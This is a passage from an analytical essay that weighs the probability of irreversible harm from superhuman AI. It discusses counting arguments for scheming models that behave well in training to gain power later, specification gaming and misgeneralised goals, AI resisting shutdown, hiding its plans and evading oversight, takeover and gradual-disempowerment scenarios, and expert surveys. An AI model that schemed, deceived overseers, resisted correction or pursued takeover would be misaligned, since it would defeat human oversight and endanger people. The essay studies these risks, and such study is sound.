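Thorstad first objects that power in this sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save the whales or benefit humanity also does better with more options. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect an agent to resist shutdown, but the claim that it would take resources from people is a conjecture.

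He also proposes adding Dreamland, a place with many connected states and no way out, where the agent does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland adds 95 states to the junction example, a patient agent with random rewards will go there 95% of the time. Either this solves the problem easily, or a clever agent would see that the dreams are much alike and ignore their number, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

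His deepest objection is that shuffled rewards reveal little about an actual agent. A person who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of those four acts would favour a crime, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to commit one, and neither would adding more crimes to the list. The likelihood depends on how the person came to have their values, a process that Turner's model leaves out.

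Tarsney partly defends the theorem. He allows an agent to rank final outcomes in any way, and finds some truth in the claim that power is useful whatever an agent wants. But in many situations nobody can tell which option offers more power without knowing the agent's goals, so the claim often can't be used to predict what the agent will do. It is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, and a superhuman AI is the agent most likely to get such a chance. However, Tarsney's random goals represent an observer's ignorance of what the agent wants, and he does not claim that training produces goals at random.

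These objections affect two premises in Carlsmith's 2021 calculation: that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones (40%), and that some deployed systems then seek power and do great damage (65%). If Thorstad persuaded a reader to lower these probabilities to a hypothetical 10% and 20%, Carlsmith's overall estimate would fall from 5% to about 0.4%.

### What training puts into a network

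Yudkowsky and Soares set out their current case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AI systems trained by anything like present methods will have preferences very unlike human ones, and that once such systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They compare training with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants but produced people who often prefer to use contraception. In the book's online supplement, they write that an AI would aim at something other than what its developers trained it for "because there are many ways to perform well in training."

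*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the book relies on extended metaphor and offers no theory that data could refute. The book's analogy with evolution is open to challenge, since selective breeding is also a form of selection and has produced reliably gentle dogs. But breeders start with an animal whose basic character they already know, while AI developers start with a network of random numbers.

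The supplement's answer is a short form of the counting argument, which Carlsmith developed at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems will scheme, meaning behave well in training to gain power later. An AI that sincerely does what its trainers reward needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well for now serves nearly all of them. More possible schemers than sincere AIs would therefore score well in training, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer unless something favours the sincere ones. Carlsmith thinks much of the case for expecting schemers depends on some version of this argument, though he admits the version he prefers is "not especially principled".

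Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers using only 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to most other sums, yet the trained network learned to add numbers it hadn't seen. In another experiment, researchers did produce networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new cases, by rewarding them for failing on new cases. Ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new cases. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

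Several people replied in the comments, including Hubinger, who argued that one should count settings of the network's internal numbers instead of functions, because a huge number of settings can produce the same simple function. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 bad functions each come from one setting and a single good function comes from 9,000. Only about 0.1% of the functions are good, but 90% of the settings produce the good one. Counting settings is therefore consistent with networks learning to add.

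The example of addition doesn't refute this corrected argument, but the argument is much harder to apply. Someone has to show that more settings produce bad goals than good ones, and nobody knows how to count the settings. As stated in *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), the argument for superintelligence works only if there is no good reason to think training selects strongly for goals that let people survive.

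One commenter pointed out that training corrects a network that adds wrongly but not a capable schemer, because the schemer gives the right answers. Belrose and Pope think scheming is also demanding, because the network has to plan at length and then change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle signs that it can get away with it. The commenter replied that anyone who discusses superhuman AI has already assumed a system capable of long plans and deception. That is a reasonable reply about ability, but a system that can deceive may still have no motive to do so.

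The 0.1% estimate is therefore hard to defend for superhuman AI. Belrose and Pope have shown that a large number of possible bad outcomes is weak evidence that one will happen, but a low probability needs evidence about the goals that training produces in very capable systems.

### What trained systems have done

Researchers have many examples of AI systems that followed their instructions literally but didn't do what their developers intended. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes in its garden. It learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry tomatoes. In these failures, called specification gaming, the developers reward something other than what they want.

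An AI can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but its training environment led it to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then cut down the forest when its developers moved it somewhere new.

Developers can sometimes correct this with a small change to the training data. In a 2022 study by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, an agent was trained to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. The agent could have learned some bizarre rule that also fitted the new examples,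 but it didn't, which is evidence against the more pessimistic counting arguments. However, the researchers could see the coin and knew what the agent had got wrong. Developers can't add the missing examples for a mistake they haven't noticed, or for a situation that has never arisen, such as an AI having the chance to take control of a country.

All of these agents were simple. Thorstad argues that systems trained on a large part of human writing are much less likely to make such mistakes, and he tested this on a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the scenario, a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the same sole aim, and it proposed sensible research. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours,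 it said no and explained that its purpose would be to save lives.

GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that a language model can understand what people mean by a badly worded request, which *Concepts are Difficult* had doubted future AI could do. It is weak evidence of how a model would act, because GPT-4o was only answering a question. It had no laboratory to run and nothing to gain, and a scheming model would have given the same answer. Thorstad acknowledges elsewhere that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to say so.

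Evidence from weaker systems also has a more general limit, because an AI could pass every test and then become dangerous as it grew more capable, even if its goals stayed the same. Thorstad points out that an AI which valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, an AI has to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that the gain outweighs the loss. Suppose an AI counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 1,000 points and each factory it builds as a gain of one. If it can build at most fifty factories, it has no reason to seize control. If seizing control would let it build a million, the same values favour a takeover. An AI that placed no value on factories beyond the first hundred would not have this reason to seize control, however capable it became.

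*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI agents, cites a systematic review that found strong evidence of specification gaming and growing evidence that systems learn the wrong goals. The review found no clear case of fully intentional power-seeking, probably because the systems were not yet sophisticated enough. That may be the reason, but the absence fits equally well with the view that training doesn't produce power-seekers. The reviewed systems also predate 2026, so the finding can't be extended to the more capable agents that followed.

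### "Not automatically nice"

In 2016 Yudkowsky listed the steps of his case and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which ones he rejected. Caplan agreed that AI systems are "not automatically nice" and accepted instrumental convergence as Yudkowsky stated it. He rejected the conclusion, along with the claim that AI might gain ability very rapidly. He thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, because no creature is automatically nice, including humans.

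Caplan is right that the phrase gives no probability. New bridges don't stand up automatically either, but people drive over them because engineers know how to build them. His comparison with humanity is less reassuring. As one reader replied, people have reasons to be decent to each other because they depend on each other, and an AI that could run its own power stations and factories would not depend on people.

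Another reader thought Caplan had conceded too much, because if an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to take resources from people, a developer could build a dangerous one by accident. This follows only if training often leaves an AI with goals that outweigh its concern for people, so the disagreement again depends on the counting argument.

A third reader gave each of Yudkowsky's four statements at most a 50% chance, multiplied them to get about 6%, and concluded there was probably nothing to worry about. Even if the multiplication is sound, 6% is a very high chance of a world-destroying superintelligence.

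Caplan found it plausible that some AI systems would be dangerous, mainly because governments would build them that way on purpose. He thought this no scarier than the governments themselves. Goertzel worried much more about malicious people using early AGI than about hard takeoffs. Forecasters who share their view should lower their estimate for AI that turns against its makers, but they should lower P(H | A and N) by less, since it also includes harm that people order. If they give a 5% chance to AI turning against its makers and an independent 30% chance to harm that people order, they should put P(H | A and N) at about 34%.

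An AI could cause an accident even if neither it nor its user were hostile. A programmer who read Caplan's post wrote that every large program has contained bugs, and that he had fixed some that corrupted files, hard drives and firmware. Each time, he started by switching something off and restoring the data from a backup. He worried about software that could act on the whole world, because the world can't be reset or restored from a backup.

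## What would make the harm impossible to undo

Since nobody can restore the world from a backup, people harmed by an AI would have to recover in other ways: by switching it off, defeating it, refusing to work for it, or outlasting it. P(U | A and N and H), the chance that nobody ever undoes the harm, is the chance that all of these fail. Five conditions would together make that happen:

- The AI, or a group of AI systems, can overcome the resistance people offer.
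- People don't notice the danger, or don't correct it, while they still can.
- No rival system is able and willing to intervene.
- The AI can keep going without human labour.
- Its goals, or whatever else drives the harm, persist.

According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. A superhuman AI would probably have most of these abilities, although its access to real-world systems would depend partly on what people connected it to.

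People may fail to correct an AI because it hides what it is doing or acts too fast. They may also see the problem but fail to agree on a response, in which case more time might not help.

A rival system could stop a dangerous AI, and one of Demski's conditions for extinction is that the AI has no peers. But the rival would also need a reason to protect people. Two AI systems that didn't care about humans might divide the world between them rather than fight.

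As long as an AI depends on human labour, people have time and bargaining power. An AI that killed the staff of its power stations before it had robots to replace them would soon lose its electricity. Intelligence alone doesn't remove this dependence, because somebody or something has to build the robots.

For the harm to be impossible to undo, the AI's goals would have to persist, because even a very long disaster can end. One critic of Christiano's forecasts imagined an immortal dictator who rules for a thousand years, after which humanity goes on to a good future. According to Yudkowsky's Gandhi argument, an AI would protect its goals indefinitely. Goertzel expected an AI's goals to drift, but that would help only if the drift returned control to people.

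The conditions are likely to occur together, because an AI that can overcome resistance can probably also hide its plans and design machines to replace workers. Multiplying their separate probabilities would therefore underestimate the chance that all of them occur.

### Sudden and gradual loss of control

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a "single decisive event", the moment humanity failed. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this decisive risk with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. Researchers usually classify these smaller harms as ethical or social problems, so a forecaster who looks only for a decisive event may leave them out.

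The five conditions apply differently to a sudden takeover, a gradual loss of control and extinction.

| Condition | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcoming resistance | Needed | Hardly needed, since people hand over control themselves | Needed, even against isolated survivors |
| No correction in time | The AI hides its plans or moves too fast | People may notice and still fail to coordinate | Correction has to fail until nobody is left |
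| No rival that intervenes | Needed | Not needed, since rivalry drives the process | Needed |
| No need for human labour | Needed to keep power | The main cause | Needed before the last people die |
| Persistence | The AI's goals have to last | Economic and political pressures have to last | Needed only until the last death |

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of gradual loss. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI seizing power. Voting and consumer choice are the visible reasons that economies and governments serve people, but the paper argues that the more important reason is that these systems can't run without human work.

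Shops reliably sell coffee, for example, because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because they can do useful work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did the work more cheaply, most of that income would stop going to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

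Governments also depend on people, who pay taxes and serve as officials and soldiers. A dictator has to keep enough of the police loyal, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues note that "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Such income doesn't always have this effect, since Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy. But even the most autocratic oil state needs human guards, and a state with AI soldiers might not.

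Competition would make the process hard to stop. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that did the same might fall behind its enemies. People would also have less reason to train for jobs that AI was about to take, so the skills needed to reverse the change would start to disappear before the jobs did.

Attempts to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This prevents poverty, but the government no longer needs its citizens' taxes, and their economic security depends on it continuing to care about them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

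Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. If the economy grew a hundredfold and people's share of it fell from nearly everything to 5%, people would be about five times richer but would control very little of what happened. This is relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. No single agent or event causes this outcome, so switching off one machine wouldn't prevent it, and much of the prevention has to come from how society uses AI and looks after people.

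Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that the usual means of correction would weaken, but they have not shown that all of them would disappear. For instance, if people still owned most companies, they could in principle vote to change how those companies behaved. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people still did a third of the work, they would keep some leverage. This objection is weaker here, because P(U | A and N and H) already assumes that progress continued as far as superhuman AI.

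Humanity could lose control even if every AI system followed its instructions, so a forecast limited to misaligned AI would probably leave this possibility out.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether an AI that wanted to exterminate humanity could do it. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then looked for one. Vermeer describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

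Researchers concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland. Civilisation might collapse, but some people would survive and could repopulate the Earth.

Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. To leave only 4,000 of eight billion people, a disease would have to kill all but one in two million. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them too.

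Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and remain in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, could make all of Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise the production of these gases without international monitors stopping it.

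The team identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of these would fail, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. But he considers it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

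This is good evidence that extinction is much harder than mass death, but weaker evidence about what would happen after a successful takeover. An AI that already controlled the world would not need to hide its factories from inspectors. If those factories released enough of the same gases, they could make the planet uninhabitable without the AI intending to kill anyone. The RAND team studied deliberate extermination by three known means, not death as a side effect of industry.

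### How many people would die after a takeover

That side effect is central to the estimates of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he assumes that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power. He estimates that about half of the people then alive would die, and puts the chance of extinction within 300 years of the takeover at about 25%. He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

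Greenblatt expects AI systems to expand their industry enormously, perhaps boiling the oceans or using up the biosphere for materials and energy. If they had no reason to spare people, everyone would die. But he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them.

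He gives an 85% chance that the AI systems would have at least a slight motive of this kind, because they cared a little themselves or because some other party, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. He also gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Together these imply about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that such a motive exists and is sufficient. He suggests it could be insufficient because the AI systems might be very impatient, might be racing each other too hard to accept the delay, or might never get around to it. He observes that human organisations hardly ever act on very small priorities unrelated to their main work, even when those would take few resources.

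After allowing for AI systems that care a good deal about people or don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. He adds about 4% for AI systems that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. The takeover itself adds another 5% or so, because killing many people might make it easier to seize or keep power. These add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

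0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51.

The result depends heavily on the 85%. One reader accepted the structure of the argument but gave at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would have even a slight reason to keep people alive. The reader thought that if developers could train an AI to care about actual people, and not some distorted substitute, they would probably have aligned it well enough to prevent a takeover. With the reader's numbers, the chance that a slight motive exists and is sufficient falls from about 70% to 12% or less. Nobody has evidence that could settle this, because no AI has been in a position to choose whether to keep people alive.

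People who survived an AI takeover would not necessarily have tolerable lives. Greenblatt notes that an AI might keep people in a shelter while it destroyed everything outside. Under his definition of takeover, AI systems hold effectively all power, so even survivors would be disempowered.

If takeover were the only route to extinction and a quarter of takeovers led to it, a 10% chance of extinction would require a 40% chance of takeover. Anyone who shares Hubinger's forecast and Greenblatt's ratio must therefore think a takeover is quite likely. People who think extinction nearly always follows a takeover can arrive at a 10% chance of extinction with a much smaller chance of takeover.

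### Christiano's breakdown

In 2023, Christiano published separate estimates for takeover, mass death and irreversible damage. Most of them cover the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Rearranging his figures so that the outcomes don't overlap gives the following.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most people die within the ten years | 11% |
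| AI takeover, and most people survive the ten years | 11% |
| Most people die without a takeover, for example in a more destructive war | 9% |
| The future is irreversibly damaged in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

His estimates are therefore 22% for takeover, 20% for mass death, and 46% for an irreversibly damaged future. More than half of that 46% involves no mass death within the ten years, so a forecast that counts only deaths would omit it.

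Christiano warned that his numbers have "0.5 significant figures" and said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. He said only one estimate, a 15% chance that AI systems built by people will take over, was related to his day job. The other 7 percentage points of takeover risk come from smarter AI systems built by AI systems that don't take over themselves.

Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average, while Christiano estimates about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill most people. The similarity of these estimates adds little confidence, because both rely on the same idea that an AI might care slightly about human survival.

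### Reasons to expect recovery

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, while people and institutions stay in control. New methods have to become products, and then organisations have to learn to use them. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity made little measurable difference to productivity, because factories first had to change their layout and how they organised work.

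AI provides some evidence of this lag. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for detecting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

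Slow adoption makes it harder for AI to become independent of human labour and gives people longer to notice gradual disempowerment. But Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden takeoff and regard superintelligence, as usually conceived, as incoherent, so much of their case is a reason to lower P(A). It is less informative about P(U | A and N and H), which applies only if they are wrong about superhuman AI. For example, self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because companies could not let them crash freely to learn, but an AI indifferent to human safety would not hold back for that reason.

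*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, accepts that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. It relies on resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. When worms first spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites. Software makers responded with safer browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Programs that automatically find flaws, far faster than an unaided person, became freely available and proved especially useful to defenders, who have better access to their own systems.

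These examples show that society can recover from attacks by people using powerful tools. But the attackers were not trying to stop the recovery and had no control over the companies making repairs. A superhuman AI might have both the motive and the means to interfere.

Competition among AI systems could prevent a takeover, because others might notice and resist an attempt. As long as no system is strong enough to win outright, each also has a reason to compromise with people and its rivals. But competition also drives gradual disempowerment, and Greenblatt lists a race between AI systems among the reasons they might not spare people. A forecaster who expects many evenly matched systems should therefore lower their estimate of the chance of a sudden takeover, and may have to raise their estimate for a gradual one.

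Another reason for hope is that early accidents might frighten people into acting. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed. Afterwards, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. In that case, people saw the damage at once, and the regulators had authority over everyone involved.

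The response to AI in 2026 was less united. By September, according to Axios, AI agents had recently acted maliciously on their own, but Trump and Huang opposed a slowdown that several company heads later supported. Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer resilience to restrictions, wrote that the American government's record on resilience had been "underwhelming". They were still waiting for concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency and audits.

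Warnings had changed what some powerful people said, but that did not mean mistakes would be reliably corrected. A company that pauses training or shelves a model after an accident shows that it can stop a system it still controls. It can also start again, and its rivals may not have stopped. An AI that could hide its intentions might cause no accident until it was too powerful to stop.

Efforts to prevent a takeover may still make a large difference. Christiano estimated a 15% chance that AI systems built by people would take over. When a reader asked, he put the chance at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, though he doubted that "no effort" had a clear meaning. He expected ordinary precautions by companies and governments to remove about 70% of the risk.

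### Harm that people can undo, and harm that comes late

An AI can make the world worse without meeting any of the five conditions. It might disable hospitals across a country for a week before engineers switch it off and repair the damage. People would still have died, and the world would be worse if the harm outweighed the good AI had done. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control but think AI will probably have some of the drawbacks of earlier technologies, such as inequality.

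The two forecasts can therefore differ greatly. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that superhuman AI arrives within ten years, a 95% chance that it then has no proof of friendliness, a 60% chance that such an AI does more harm than good, and a 5% chance that nobody ever undoes that harm. The chance of a worse world is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 28.5%, and the chance of a permanently worse one is 5% of that, or about 1.4%.

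A forecast that requires both the AI's arrival and the harm to fall within ten years leaves out much of the possible harm. Christiano's ten years start when people build powerful AI. If that happens in 2034, his forecast runs to 2044, and a forecast ending in 2036 covers only two of those years. Greenblatt's extinction estimate covers 300 years. A sudden takeover could be complete within months, but people might live under it for generations before dying out.

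A forecast with a deadline is more likely to miss gradual disempowerment than any other route to irreversible harm. Suppose people make 90% of important economic decisions in 2032, and their share falls steadily to 10% by 2062. In 2036 they would still make 79% of them. A forecast that ended that year would count only about 11 of the 80 percentage points lost, even if the decline had already become impossible to stop.

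## What experts and forecasters answer when asked

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who writes on LessWrong as XiXiDu, began emailing researchers questions about the risks of AI. He published the answers over the next two years, including Demski's. At first he asked for the probability of human extinction given badly done AI. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces his last version, which asks for the probability of human extinction within 100 years as a result of AI that can modify itself and is "not provably non-dangerous". Both versions assume that somebody builds the AI, so the answers don't include P(A), the probability that such AI arrives.

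Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, replied in 2011 that the answer depended on the period. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI he said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Even his lower figure is fifty times Demski's 0.1%. Kruel chose the interviewees himself and told them that the interviews were informal, so the answers don't show how common each opinion was among researchers.

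### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals four times. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and the 2022 survey had 738. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that the median respondent in both years gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Another research team asked a similar question in 2022 and got 2%.

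The 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey did not all receive the same questions about extinction. One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. It set no date and did not require the AI to be superhuman. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

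AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10% and the mean was 18%, based on 1,489 answers, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, with some going up to 100%. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

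The median doubled between these two surveys, but opinion probably moved much less. Respondents tend to give round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them answer 10% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% already did so in 2023, depending on the question. A modest increase in that share was enough to double the median, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18%.

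The mean is far above the median because a minority gives very large numbers. If nine people say 1% and the tenth says 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%. The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean makes more sense for somebody who can't tell which respondents are right and so weights them equally. But the mean depends heavily on how many alarmed people answered the survey.

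Researchers disagree just as much when the question sets a deadline. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put it between 60% and 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said nobody knows enough to estimate it.

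### Tournaments and panels

Superforecasters usually give lower probabilities than AI researchers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 superforecasters and 80 experts together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they could try to persuade each other. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, participants gave separate forecasts for catastrophe (at least 10% of the world's population dying within five years) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 people surviving).

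The median superforecaster in the tournament gave AI a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 0.0001% chance, or one in a million, of causing extinction. For 2100, the figures were 2.13% and 0.38%. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.35% by 2030 and 12% by 2100, and the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%. The middle 90% of individual answers on extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

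The superforecasters' figure was low partly because they doubted that powerful AI would arrive. When the organisers asked them to assume AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2070, they more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction by 2100. But four times 0.38% is only about 1.5%, so they must also have thought that people would probably survive such an AI.

The institute put a similar question to its LEAP panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report on a Bloomberg article, gives the overall medians. Experts put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on this scale at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Superforecasters gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% for the same years.

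None of these dates is ten years away, but spreading the risk between 2030 and 2050 evenly over those years gives an estimate, by the end of 2036, of about 0.8% for the experts and 0.3% for the superforecasters. Hubinger's figure for the death of everyone is more than ten times the experts' figure for the death of a tenth of humanity.

The panel also considered two scenarios described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

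| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario nearly assumes that superhuman AI has arrived, so these answers are close to conditional on A. Spreading the risk evenly again gives about 2% by the end of 2036. The median expert therefore disagrees with Hubinger about more than when such AI will arrive.

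The superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was ten times as high in the LEAP survey as in the tournament, although 2030 was four years closer. The experts' median for 2100 fell from 12% to 5%. The two projects did not have the same participants, so these differences may reflect who took part as much as any change of mind.

LEAP's median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% from the median expert and 35% from the public. Both superforecasters and experts thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. That implies a chance of roughly 16–18% by then.

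A different panel was much more pessimistic about the near future. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which participants revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. In late 2025, its 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of these more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one such outcome would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the combined chance implied by the experts' answers is probably lower, but it is still hard to reconcile with LEAP's 16–18%, which includes events that kill only 50 people. People who rate many risks one by one may not notice the combined chance their answers imply.

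### Estimates from people close to the work

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk and AI safety. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and all of them from 5% to 95%.

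These respondents' median estimates were a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033, where AGI means AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected AGI earlier tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

The survey gave no figure for the next ten years, so a reader discussing the results asked Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, for his chance of human extinction in that time. He put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Combining that with Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover gives about 9%. This is close to Hubinger's figure but not directly comparable, because Greenblatt's 25% covers 300 years. In the same discussion, Greenblatt said he imagined most of the deaths coming within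 a few years, while full extinction might take considerably longer. Shlegeris's implied chance of extinction within ten years is therefore lower than 9%.

Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that Hubinger was giving a personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC in the same week that a 10% chance within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Legg had said much the same fifteen years earlier.

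*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. It also cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk at about 50%, without giving a date, in a series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%, which he called absurdly high.

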